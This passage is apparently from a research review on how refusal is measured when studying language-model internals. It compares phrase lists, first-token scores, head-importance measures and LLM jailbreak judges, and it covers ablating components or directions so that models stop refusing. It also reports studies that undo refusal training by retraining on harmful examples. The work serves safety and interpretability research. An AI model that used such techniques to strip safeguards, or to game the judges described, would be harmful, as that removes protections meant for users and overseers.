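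Howard and colleagues provide the best evidence on missed refusals. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven unedited models and used the majority vote of three safety classifiers as the reference. Their list of opening phrases missed 8.4% of 8,512 refusals. It missed 2.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 20.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, even though they had added phrases for each model. False alarms stayed below 2% on every test set. At those miss rates, if both models refused 90% of prompts, the list would give refusal rates of about 88% for Llama and 72% for Qwen.

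The reference labels also contain errors. When three authors labelled 50 responses by hand, the classifiers' vote matched the human majority on 45. The classifiers labelled the other five as refusals, but most of the humans did not. In two of those five, the model declined requests about things that don't exist, the medical records of Sherlock Holmes and the GPS coordinates of Wonderland. Some of the refusals that the list appeared to miss may therefore not have been refusals.

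The result also depends heavily on the prompts. On the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, the test set that Arditi and colleagues used, Qwen2.5 refused 91 times, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Nearly all of the 225 refusals that the list missed for this model must therefore have come from the other two test sets. A phrase list can be very accurate before any intervention if the model refuses blatantly harmful requests in one standard way, but these counts don't show how well the list works after an intervention changes that wording.

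### How phrase lists fail

This evidence comes from unedited models, so we have to infer from how each failure arises whether it affects all interventions alike or only some of them.

#### Polite apologies

Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, trained models to answer medical and legal questions for some users and refuse them for others. A list containing words like "sorry" wrongly flagged many answers as refusals, such as a medical answer that opens "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then gives advice. Refusals were also hard to match because the models varied their wording, even though their instructions gave them an exact sentence to use. Saha and colleagues switched to an LLM judge but don't report how often it disagreed with string matching.

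Sympathetic apologies depend mostly on the topic. A sweep normally uses the same prompts for every component, so these false alarms should occur at a similar rate after each intervention that gets the model to answer. They should also be rare on the usual sets of harmful requests, few of which call for condolences. An exception would be an intervention that changes the model's tone, such as one that makes it more sympathetic in general.

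#### Disclaimers inside full answers

Suppose someone asks for stretches to do at a desk and the model replies, "As an AI, I don't have a body, but here are three that many people find useful." The answer is complete, but it contains a phrase from Arditi and colleagues' list.

Models differ a lot in how often they open an answer with a statement about being an AI. In the second set of responses from Kashif and colleagues, 25 of Llama's 57 answers did so, compared with 11 of the 240 from Gemma and Mistral. The three phrases Kashif and colleagues used did not match most of these disclaimers, but a list that included "As an AI" could have flagged close to half of Llama's answers as refusals, and about one in twenty of the other models' answers.

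Warnings cause the same problem in technical subjects. "Block potentially malicious traffic at the firewall" is ordinary security advice, but it would match the refusal patterns used by Campbell and colleagues. They ranked defensive tasks by refusal rate, with system hardening at 43.8%, malware analysis at 34.3% and log analysis at zero. That ranking may partly reflect how often normal answers about each task contain such warnings.

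This failure is likely to affect some interventions more than others. If ablating either of two components removes the same number of refusals, but only one ablation leaves disclaimers in the answers, that component will look less important, as in the earlier worked example.

#### Evasive replies and unlisted refusals

A model can decline without using any listed phrase. One reply in Howard and colleagues' data begins, "I understand you're looking for some fun, but I want to steer clear", and then avoids writing anything hurtful.

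Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, sorted the missed refusals by how each one opened. Deflections made up 37%, and another 26% objected to the request, for example by pointing out that it was illegal or rested on a false premise. A further 25% were explicit refusals in words that the list lacked, such as "No, I cannot". The mix varied by model. Deflections made up 134 of Qwen2.5's 225 misses but only 11 of the newer Qwen3.8's 127. Qwen3.8's most common type of miss was the explicit refusal in unlisted words.

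If a model evades at the same rate after every intervention, the list will undercount refusals each time, but the ranking will stay the same. But a change that affects a model's wording may barely affect whether it refuses. Howard and colleagues found a clear case by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. They took harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 7B refuses when it always picks the most likely token, and drew 10,190 responses at each temperature. The figures below are shares of all those responses.

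| Temperature | Refusals according to the three classifiers | Refusals that begin with a listed phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95.6% | 72.5% |
| 1.5 | 93.9% | 61.7% |
| 2.0 | 92.5% | 47.3% |

Doubling the temperature reduced refusals by about three percentage points according to the classifiers' vote, but by 25 according to the phrase list. The model and prompts stayed the same, and the phrase list's sensitivity fell from 76% to 51% because fewer refusals began with the usual phrases.

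Intervening on a component could have the same effect as changing the temperature. An attention head might do little except make the word "sorry" more likely at the start of a refusal. Ablating it would leave the model refusing in different words, but string matching would rank it as one of the most important heads for refusal. Of the failures on unedited models, this is probably the most serious for interpretability, because it confuses a component that controls the wording of a refusal with one that controls whether the model refuses.

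#### Refusals that open as if complying

If a user asks for fake reviews, the response "I can help you with creative writing, but I cannot generate fake reviews" is a refusal. Searching the whole response for "I cannot" detects it, but checking only the opening misses it. Adding "I can help" to the list of refusal phrases would not work, because many real answers begin that way.

Such responses were rare in the unedited models that Howard and colleagues tested. They made up 31 of the 8,512 refusals, and all but one were from Gemma-4-E2B, Gemma-4-E4B and Llama 3.1. The refusal typically began about 22 tokens in, and in all but one case it came within the first 64, so even a fairly short response is usually long enough to include it.

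At that frequency the error hardly affects a ranking. It could become common after an intervention that makes the model open agreeably without making it more willing to help, and a list that checks only the opening would overrate that intervention. Conversely, a response that declines and then supplies the content anyway counts as a refusal with either window, which would make an intervention look weaker than it is.

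### A harm score that falls when the model becomes less safe

Some studies use keywords to measure harm instead of refusal. Akram and colleagues gave each response ten points for every different word it contained from a list covering violence, crime, dangerous information, privacy and deception, up to 100 points. The program also matched words inside longer ones, so "harmless" counted as "harm" and "addressed" as "address".

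Refusals tend to contain these words because they explain what is wrong with a request. A refusal that declines to "address" a request because the answer would be "harmful and illegal" scores 30, while a dangerous answer that avoids every listed word scores 0.

Akram and colleagues saw the effect in their own results. They trained Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods to make the training harder to undo, and then retrained each version on 500 harmful examples. Before the retraining, all three versions refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards they refused between 20% and 50%, yet the average harm score fell from 24 to 20 for one version and from 27 to 19 for another, and stayed at 26 for the third. The two scores fell because many of the refusals had disappeared, along with the warnings they contained, not because the models had become safer.

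The study used only ten prompts, so it provides little evidence about which defence works best. Repeating one configuration from scratch gave a refusal rate after the attack of 40% instead of 20%. The problem with the harm score, however, comes from the word list itself and does not depend on the small samples. For this reason, the study relied mainly on a commercial moderation tool to measure content safety.

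For a ranking, this is worse than ordinary false alarms. The earlier result that constant errors preserve the order holds only if the detector flags real cases more often than others. If refusals contain more harm words than harmful answers do, the slope is negative. Ranking components by how much their ablation raises the harm score would then tend to put the components that matter most for refusal at the bottom, even if the error rates were identical for every intervention.

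## First-token scores and other measures taken without reading the answer

String matching can start only once the model has written its responses. Several other measures need less compute because they use only the model's prediction for the first token of its answer, or the activations behind that prediction. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, estimated that scoring a model's attention heads with their measure took about six GPU hours, compared with roughly 850 for methods that generate up to 128 tokens per response.

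### The log-odds of a refusing first token

Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model opens most of its refusals with one or two characteristic phrases. For each model family they listed the tokens that begin those phrases, and they used the list to compute a score:

*P* = sum of the probabilities of the listed tokens

score = log(*P* / (1 − *P*))

The score is 0 when a refusing first token is as likely as not (*P* = 0.5). It is 2.2 when *P* is 0.9, 4.6 when *P* is 0.99 and 6.9 when *P* is 0.999. When *P* is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the score is −2.2, −4.6 and −6.9 respectively.

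The token lists for Gemma, Yi, Llama-2 and Llama-3 contain only "I", from "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and Qwen's list adds "As", from "As an AI". This works as long as the model rarely starts an ordinary answer with "I". Arditi and colleagues show that the score separates harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma 2B, but that check covers one unedited model and compares two sets of prompts rather than two ways of labelling a response. They report no comparison with string matching, so the paper doesn't show how closely the two methods would agree, especially after an intervention.

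The study nevertheless relied on the score to choose among its candidate directions. For each candidate, the procedure was:

1. Ablate the direction and average the score over 32 harmful prompts. Lower is better.
2. Add the direction and average the score over 32 harmless prompts. Reject the candidate unless the average is above 0.
3. Ablate the direction on the harmless prompts and measure how far the model's next-token predictions move. Reject the candidate if they move too far.
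4. Reject any candidate from the last fifth of the layers.

The candidate with the lowest average in the first step won. Even for the 72-billion-parameter model, this took only about an hour.

The fourth rule is there because a direction near the end of the network may do little except make the token "I" more likely. Ablating it would lower the score sharply, but the model might still refuse in other words. Arditi and colleagues also asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a stock refusal word for word, and it did, which suggests that their edit had not simply blocked the usual phrases. A sweep over attention heads has no such rule unless the researcher adds one, and heads in the last layers are the most likely to need it.

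Arditi and colleagues also used the score to filter their data, dropping harmful prompts that scored below 0 and harmless prompts that scored above 0. A harmful prompt that the model refuses with an unlisted opening would score below 0 and be dropped, so the comparison of directions mainly covers refusals that begin with a listed opening. One of the 13 directions finally chosen, the one for Llama-3 70B, was close to a cut-off. It passed the second step with an average score of 0.126, equivalent to a probability of 53%, and a slightly different token list could have disqualified it.

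### Ships: how far the prediction moves

Zhou and colleagues avoided token lists altogether. Their Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, compares the model's whole next-token prediction before and after the ablation of a head *h*. For a harmful prompt *q*,

Ships(*q*, *h*) = *D*(*p* ‖ *p*ₕ) = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *p*ₕ(*t*))

where *p*(*t*) is the original probability of token *t*, *p*ₕ(*t*) is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the ablation changes nothing and positive otherwise.

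The Ships formula has no term for refusal. Zhou and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model refuses harmful prompts very consistently, and that most heads are redundant, so any departure from the usual prediction suggests a shift towards compliance. But a head could also move the prediction from one refusing word to another, or make refusal even more likely, and Ships would count either change towards the head's score.

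Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request starts with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with probability 0.05 and "Sure" with probability 0.05. Ablating head C moves some probability from "I" to "Sorry", and ablating head D moves the same amount from "I" to "Sure".

| | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Ships | Log-odds, listing "I" | Log-odds, listing "I" and "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
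| Unedited | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| C ablated | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0 | 2.9 |
| D ablated | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.2 |

Only D affects whether the model refuses, yet Ships ranks the two heads equally. The log-odds score also ranks them equally if its token list contains only "I", but distinguishes them if the list also includes "Sorry". A token list can therefore do better than Ships, but only if it covers the openings the model uses both before and after the edit.

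Zhou and colleagues also defined a version for a whole set of prompts, which leaves out the vocabulary too. They collected the top layer's activations on every harmful prompt, found the few main patterns of variation among them by singular value decomposition, and repeated this with a head ablated. The score is the total angle between the two sets of patterns:

Ships(*Q*, *h*) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

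Here *Q* is the set of prompts, *m* is the number of patterns kept, and each φ is a principal angle, which measures how far one set of patterns has rotated from the other. A large rotation means the head matters for how the model represents harmful prompts, though the model may not use that representation to decide whether to refuse them.

To check whether these scores identify heads that matter for safety, Zhou and colleagues ablated the high-scoring heads, let the model write full responses and counted refusals by keyword. They also repeated the keyword count while ablating each of Llama-2 7B's 1,024 heads in turn. They present those counts as support for Ships, but the main paper does not report a correlation between the Ships ranking and the keyword ranking. Such a correlation would not show whether Ships ranks heads as a strong judge would, because the keyword count is not a strong judge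 either.

### Projection onto a refusal direction

The cheapest measure needs no intervention. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the stream's position along a refusal direction *r* is the sum of what the components contribute:

stream · *r* = embedding · *r* + Σ (output of component · *r*)

The embedding is the residual stream's value before the first layer. One run of the model on a prompt gives a score for every head and MLP, whereas an ablation sweep requires a separate run for each.

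Arditi and colleagues used this to pick the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction on harmful prompts. When they added a nonsense string that stops the model from refusing, those heads wrote much less along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) took the same approach to a task in which a model completes a sentence by choosing the correct name from two. It reports that most components had low scores, and that only one group of heads, already known from earlier work on the task, wrote differently when the order of the names changed.

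A projection can single out sensible components, but what it measures depends on what the direction represents. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model cannot answer, such as those about people who don't exist. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts, each containing an unsafe request, an unanswerable question, and an answerable counterpart to each. In the layer where the two refusal directions were most alike, their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested.

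When scored on the safety direction, a head that writes only along the "don't know" direction would therefore get 70% to 79% of the score of a head that writes equally strongly along the safety direction. Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations. Those trained to recognise safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above chance. A direction computed from safety refusals may therefore capture refusal more generally, not just safety refusals.

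Projection scores can also inherit the faults of a first-token score. Arditi and colleagues projected the heads onto a direction they had selected using the log-odds score. A bias towards components that control the word "I" could therefore pass from that score to the projections without anyone reading a response.

### Partial credit

A refusal label changes only when an intervention turns a refusal into a non-refusal, or the reverse. If the model always writes its most likely token, lowering the probability of a refusing first token from 0.999 to 0.73 usually leaves the response unchanged. String matching then detects no effect, although the log-odds of that token fall from 6.9 to 1.0.

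This matters most when several components contribute to refusal. Suppose that the log-odds of refusal are 5 and that each of two heads contributes 4. Ablating either head leaves 1, so the model still refuses and string matching scores both heads at zero. If their effects add up, ablating both leaves −3 and the model complies. A sweep that ablates one head at a time would miss both heads if it used a yes-or-no label, but would find them if it used a continuous score. A refusal count cannot show whether the 336 heads that all tied in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* include heads like these or are all inert.

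Continuous scores also reduce the noise. By the earlier calculation, a perfect detector would need about 770 prompts per component to tell a refusal rate of 0.95 from one of 0.97. If a first-token score gave those values as probabilities on every prompt, a few prompts would be enough. In practice the scores vary from prompt to prompt, but the researcher no longer has to estimate a probability by counting yes-or-no outcomes.

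The drawback is that partial credit can add up to more than full credit. The table below compares two components on ten prompts, each with log-odds of 5 before the intervention.

| Component ablated | Log-odds afterwards | Average fall in log-odds | Average fall in probability | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 on all ten prompts | 4 | 0.26 | 0 |
| F | −5 on three prompts, 5 on the other seven | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |

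E matters more by average log-odds, but F matters more by average probability and by the number of lost refusals. All three columns describe the same predictions, so the difference in ranking is not a detector error. E is worth including if the aim is to find every component that contributes to refusal, but F is the better choice if the aim is to find which single ablation makes the model comply.

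Log-odds also keep rewarding an intervention after refusal has become very unlikely. The directions that Arditi and colleagues selected lowered the average score to −4.4 in Qwen 1.8B and −14.4 in Gemma 2B, or probabilities of about 1 in 80 and 1 in 1.9 million. If two candidates for the same model differed by that much, the second would score much better under the selection rule, even though the model would almost never start with a listed token under either. Capping the credit for each prompt would reduce this problem, but the level of the cap would be one more arbitrary choice.

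### Refusals that the first token does not settle

A first-token score works best when the first word determines whether the model refuses or complies. The first word often does so for blatantly harmful requests, which models such as Qwen2.5 7B refuse in one standard way.

In other cases, the first token can mislead. The flat-Earth answer from the edited Llama-3 70B began "I'm happy to help!" Its first token is "I", the only refusal token listed for Llama-3. Because "I" was the most likely first token, the log-odds score would probably have been high, even though string matching correctly found no refusal phrase. The edited Qwen 72B opened one response with "As an AI language model", declined the request, and then began to answer it. Both the first-token score and string matching would have recorded a refusal.

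A first-token score can also be right where a phrase list is wrong. The deflection quoted earlier from Howard and colleagues contains no listed phrase but starts with "I". A token list that contains only "I" would miss a refusal that starts "No, I cannot", while a phrase list that searches the whole response would catch it. Because the two detectors make different errors, neither can replace a strong judge in a test of the other.

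A first-token score, like a phrase list that checks only the opening, overstates the effect of an intervention that makes the model open compliantly and then refuse or deflect. Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose a more basic problem, because their first token is part of the reasoning. The researcher has to either let the model finish reasoning, which loses much of the reduction in computation, or supply the reasoning, which changes the behaviour being measured.

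### The same predictions under two metrics

The best evidence that the choice of metric can change which parts of a model look important comes from outside refusal research. Zhang and Nanda used tasks with one-word answers, where the model's prediction is the behaviour being studied, so no detector is needed.

One task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They took 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the subject, either by replacing it with a similar one (the Colosseum) or by adding random noise to its representation. They then restored the original MLP outputs at one token position and five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They used two metrics:

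- the probability of the right answer ("Paris")
- the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one ("Paris" minus "Rome"), where a logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability

An influential earlier study concluded that the model retrieves a fact mainly at the last token of the subject. To test this, Zhang and Nanda divided the sum of the effects over all layers at that token by the sum at the subject's middle tokens.

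| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With replacement, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. With noise, the two metrics differ on which position matters more. Both are calculated from the same predictions under the same interventions, so detector errors cannot explain these differences.

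Their other main task was the name completion mentioned above, in a smaller model, GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that make the right answer less likely. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing a name, logit difference detected both heads but probability missed one. The corruption had already cut the probability of the right answer to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. With a stronger corruption, the probability of the right answer was only 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads.

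The disagreement was limited. With the milder replacement, the two metrics detected the same number of heads in each of the other four groups in the known circuit. They differed over a component that works against the behaviour, where the probability was already at the end of its scale and could not move any further.

Refusal has the same problem at the other end. Unedited chat models refuse nearly every request in the usual harmful test sets, so ablating a head that works against refusal can hardly raise the refusal rate. Neither string matching nor a strong judge would reveal such a head on those prompts, but log-odds could, because a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the score. A head that promotes refusal would stand out under every metric.

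Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because it cancels out effects that the two answers share. A head that makes every name more likely raises the scores for "John" and "Mary" alike and leaves the difference unchanged. The log-odds of refusal have a similar form but don't cancel shared effects in this way, because they compare a few tokens with the entire rest of the vocabulary. A head that makes the model more likely to speak in the first person would raise the score for "I" whether the sentence went on to decline or to offer help. Comparing a refusing opening with a matching compliant one would be closer to logit difference, though a compliant response can open in many more ways than an answer like "Rome".

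### A case where two metrics agreed

A change of metric does not always matter. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that let a model follow formatting instructions. They copied the weights of one component at a time from an instruction-trained model into its base version and measured how much of the trained model's internal state this restored. Their main metric was similarity to a direction that represents the instruction, which is similar to the projection score. They compared it with the KL divergence over the model's next-token predictions, which Ships also uses.

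For Llama-3.1 8B and an instruction to write in capital letters, the paper describes the two importance maps as nearly identical, with high overlap among the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons. The comparison covers only this model and task, and the text gives no overlap figure or rank correlation.

The task may also have favoured agreement. An instruction to write in capitals affects the first word, so the internal direction and the next-token prediction probably carry much the same information. Refusals that begin "I cannot" resemble this case, unlike those that emerge halfway through a paragraph. The result therefore gives some reason to expect an activation-based score and a first-token score to agree on stock refusals, but it is no evidence about whether either would agree with a judge that reads the whole answer.

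### Importance methods can disagree without any detector

Sun and colleagues found a much larger difference when they kept the metric and changed the intervention. Copying activations highlighted heads in the middle layers, while copying weights highlighted neurons in the early layers, and the top-ranked components overlapped little. Zhou and colleagues report something similar for safety. They ablated heads in Llama-2 7B either by flattening their attention, so that each head treats all earlier tokens alike, or by shrinking their output. The two methods' ten highest-scoring heads overlapped minimally, although both sets were scored with Ships.

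The most direct figures come from reward models, which are trained to give a response a single number for quality. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, scored the 64 attention and MLP blocks of two such models in two ways. Attribution projects each block's output onto the direction that the model uses to compute the reward, just as the projection score does with a refusal direction. Patching replaces a block's output on a preferred response with its output on a worse one and measures the change in reward. These are the Spearman correlations between the two rankings:

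| Type of response pair | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

On the helpfulness pair, attribution ranked the MLPs of Skywork's last three layers highest. Patching ranked the first two MLPs and the first attention block highest, and found near-zero effects for the late MLPs. Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, because other paths can make up for a late block, but nothing later in the network can repair damage to the first layers. Each of the six correlations comes from a single pair of responses, so the exact values mean little, but attribution did not predict the effect of patching at all well in any of them.

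This result compares two importance methods, not two refusal detectors. Both methods used the same reward, which the model computes exactly, so labelling error could not distort either ranking. For refusal, the result is evidence against replacing ablation with projection scores, even if the direction is perfect and every response is correctly labelled.

Different interventions can also give different results for a mathematical reason. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the effect of patching depends on how much a component's activity differs between two prompts, while the effect of ablation depends on how active the component is on the prompt in question. Neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions. Patching a head that is equally active on harmful and harmless prompts from one to the other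 would have no effect, but ablating it could still stop the model from refusing.

A low correlation between a projection ranking and a judge's ranking after ablation would be hard to interpret, because the importance method, the scale of the metric or the detector could cause it. To isolate the detector's effect, researchers would have to ablate the same components in the same way on the same prompts and change only how they score the result.

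## Safety classifiers and LLM judges

Detectors that process the whole response can avoid many of the mistakes of a phrase list or a first-token score. For example, they may recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words, or an answer that follows a disclaimer. However, several widely used detectors measure whether a response is harmful, not whether it is a refusal.

### What each evaluator receives and returns

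In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to moderate conversations. The model takes a list of risk categories and either a user's request or an assistant's response, then labels the text safe or unsafe and names any categories that apply. Researchers can change the list without retraining the model, so two studies that use Llama Guard may define harm differently.

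*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a classifier with a narrower task. Given a description of one harmful behaviour, it decides whether a response is an instance of that behaviour.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a model that takes a request and its response together and returns three labels, including one for refusal that is separate from harm.

The StrongREJECT evaluator of Souly and colleagues has two versions. The rubric version gives a general language model the request, the response and grading instructions, then combines the model's ratings using the formula given earlier. For the fine-tuned version, they trained a small model on about 15,000 responses scored by the rubric version. This model returns only the final score, without a separate refusal label.

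| Evaluator | Built on | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B | Is this text unsafe under the listed categories? | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2 13B | Is the response an instance of this harmful behaviour? | Yes or no |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B | Is the request harmful? Does the response refuse? Is the response harmful? | Three yes-or-no labels |
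| StrongREJECT, rubric | Any general model; Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini | Does the response refuse? How convincing and specific is it? | One label and two ratings, combined into a score from 0 to 1 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | Gemma 2B | How useful is the response for the forbidden request? | A score from 0 to 1 |

### Refusal and harm are different labels

Rao and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. A model might give the right command, or it might misread the question and decline to assist with violence. Both responses are safe, so a correct harm classifier gives them the same label, whereas a correct refusal classifier distinguishes them.

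Researchers who have only a harm classifier often count every safe response as a refusal, as Abu Shairah and colleagues did in the study of defended models described earlier. Rao and colleagues tested this shortcut against human labels. The table gives F1 scores for detecting refusals. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are refusals) with recall (the share of refusals that the detector flags, *s* in the earlier formula). A perfect detector scores 100.

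| Detector | All prompts | Harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 66.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama Guard 2, counting "safe" as refusal | 53.8 | 82.2 |
| HarmBench classifier, counting "no" as refusal | 73.1 | 89.8 |
| WildGuard | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4 (a version from January 2024) | 92.4 | 93.9 |

The shortcut works much better on harmful prompts, where most responses that aren't refusals are harmful. Most sweeps use such prompts, so a harm classifier may be adequate for the unedited model. WildGuard had an advantage in this test because many of its training examples came from the same synthetic sources as the test set. On responses to XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, WildGuard scored 92.8 and GPT-4 98.1.

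Even on harmful prompts, an intervention can stop a model from refusing without making its answers harmful. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating component G turns 40 of the refusals into detailed harmful answers, while ablating H turns 60 of them into vague, harmless remarks. Even with no classification errors, a refusal classifier ranks H first because ablating it removes more refusals, while a harm classifier ranks G first because ablating H produces nothing harmful. Degenerate output can cause the same disagreement.

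Comparing a refusal detector with a strong judge tests the detector only if both measure the same thing. A phrase list that detects refusals and a judge that scores harmfulness, for example, will disagree partly because refusal and harmfulness are defined differently.

People also find refusal easier to label than harm. In a study by Rao and colleagues, three annotators labelled each response. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harmful responses. In a separate audit of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority on 95% of refusal labels but only 82% of harmful-response labels.

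### How prompts and thresholds change a judge's labels

The grading instructions for an LLM judge usually include a question and a list of permitted answers. A short program extracts the label from the judge's reply. In the simplest form, the judge answers one question with one word. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) asked a judge whether a response complied with a harmful request by providing harmful content, and used the judge's first token, "Yes" or "No", as the label. The judge received only the first 512 tokens of the response.

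*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces a version of the StrongREJECT rubric in which the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a refusal label and two ratings from 1 to 5. If the judge is unsure between two ratings, it should choose the higher.

That tie-break can change a label. A response that doesn't refuse and gets 3 for both ratings scores 0.5, since the formula rescales each rating from 0 to 1. If one rating is borderline between 3 and 4, the rule makes it a 4 and the score rises to 0.625. A researcher who counts only scores above 0.5 as successful attacks would count this response only because of the tie-break.

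Categories between refusal and compliance have a larger effect. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, asked two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to label about 35,000 responses as refusal, partial or compliance. The judges agreed on 89.1%, with a kappa of 0.62. Researchers who need a yes-or-no label have to put the partial responses on one side or the other. Larsen's table of the judges' labels gives these results for the two choices:

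| Partial responses count as | Refusal rate, Llama | Refusal rate, Haiku | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 87.0% | 80.4% | 92.2% | 0.72 |
| Refusal | 94.4% | 91.7% | 94.2% | 0.55 |

Reclassifying the partial responses changes Haiku's refusal rate by 11 points, more than replacing Haiku with Llama does under either rule. The choice of rule matters for a ranking if some interventions produce more hedged answers than others.

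Larsen's published prompt names the three categories without defining them, which probably contributed to the disagreement. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave its judge, Claude Opus 4.7, written rulings on six kinds of borderline case. For example, a deflection with no substance counted as a refusal because the user received nothing to act on, and a reply that only asked for missing information counted as ambiguous. Readers can see from such rules what the judge was supposed to measure, though the labels may still be wrong.

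LLM judges can give different verdicts when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of differently worded instructions for the same decision, and repeated each instruction to measure how much verdicts varied without rewording. Rewording reduced agreement by more than this noise on all four tasks. The effect was about three times as large for rating a summary from 1 to 5 as for the next most sensitive task. None of the tasks concerned safety, but the result gives some reason to trust a yes-or-no refusal label more than a rating of usefulness.

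*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran five published evaluators with the same judge model, Qwen3.8-27B-Uncensored, to isolate the effect of the grading procedure. On 400 human-labelled responses, the JailbreakBench prompt, which asks for a single overall verdict, reached an F1 of 81.2. The StrongREJECT rubric reached 89.8, and JADES, which splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and grades them separately, reached 92.5. The dataset comes from the same group as JADES, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success, but JADES and StrongREJECT also came first and second on a dataset from a different group.

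The choice of judge model also matters. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, asked 29 models to write malicious software and had three judges label the responses. The second column compares the judges' labels with experts' labels on a sample of 300 responses.

| Judge | Agreement with experts on refusal | Average refusal rate over 29 models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 45.1% |
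| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o-mini erred mostly by labelling too many responses as refusals. It did this on 24.7% of the sample, judged against the experts' labels, and missed refusals on 1.3%. The refusal rate it reported exceeded GPT-4o's by 3 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model being judged. The earlier cost estimate for a sweep of attention heads also uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

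### Samples on which judges did badly

The most pessimistic result comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They gave 100 harmful requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, directly or through one of four jailbreaks. They collected 6,642 human labels for the responses and compared them with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

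The main comparison used a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges did only slightly better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Accuracy also varied with the model, attack and topic. When the researchers asked for harmful content directly, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. The order of difficulty changed for other attacks. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. Moving JailJudge's threshold did not solve the problem, because its scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

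These figures come from a filtered sample, so they don't mean that the judges would be wrong on half of all responses. To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues sent human labellers only the responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT evaluator had scored above 0.5. This removed nearly all the plain refusals and kept StrongREJECT's false alarms. The labellers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, so StrongREJECT had been wrong on 78% of the responses it flagged. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the evaluator many chances to make a mistake.

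Suppose a sweep produces 10,000 responses, of which 9,500 are easy and 500 are as hard as those in the study. A judge that labels all the easy ones correctly and guesses on the rest is right 97.5% of the time. But if one intervention produces most of the hard responses, the judge's estimate for that intervention could be useless.

The human labellers also counted a response as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even with significant caveats or unworkable instructions. StrongREJECT measures usefulness instead, so some of its disagreements with the labellers may have come from this difference in definition.

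Gao used a more ordinary sample, the 596 responses in the HarmBench classifier's own validation set. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao compared their majority vote with the verdicts of the classifier and three small LLM judges. Here precision and recall refer to harmful responses, and the last column is calculated from the published values.

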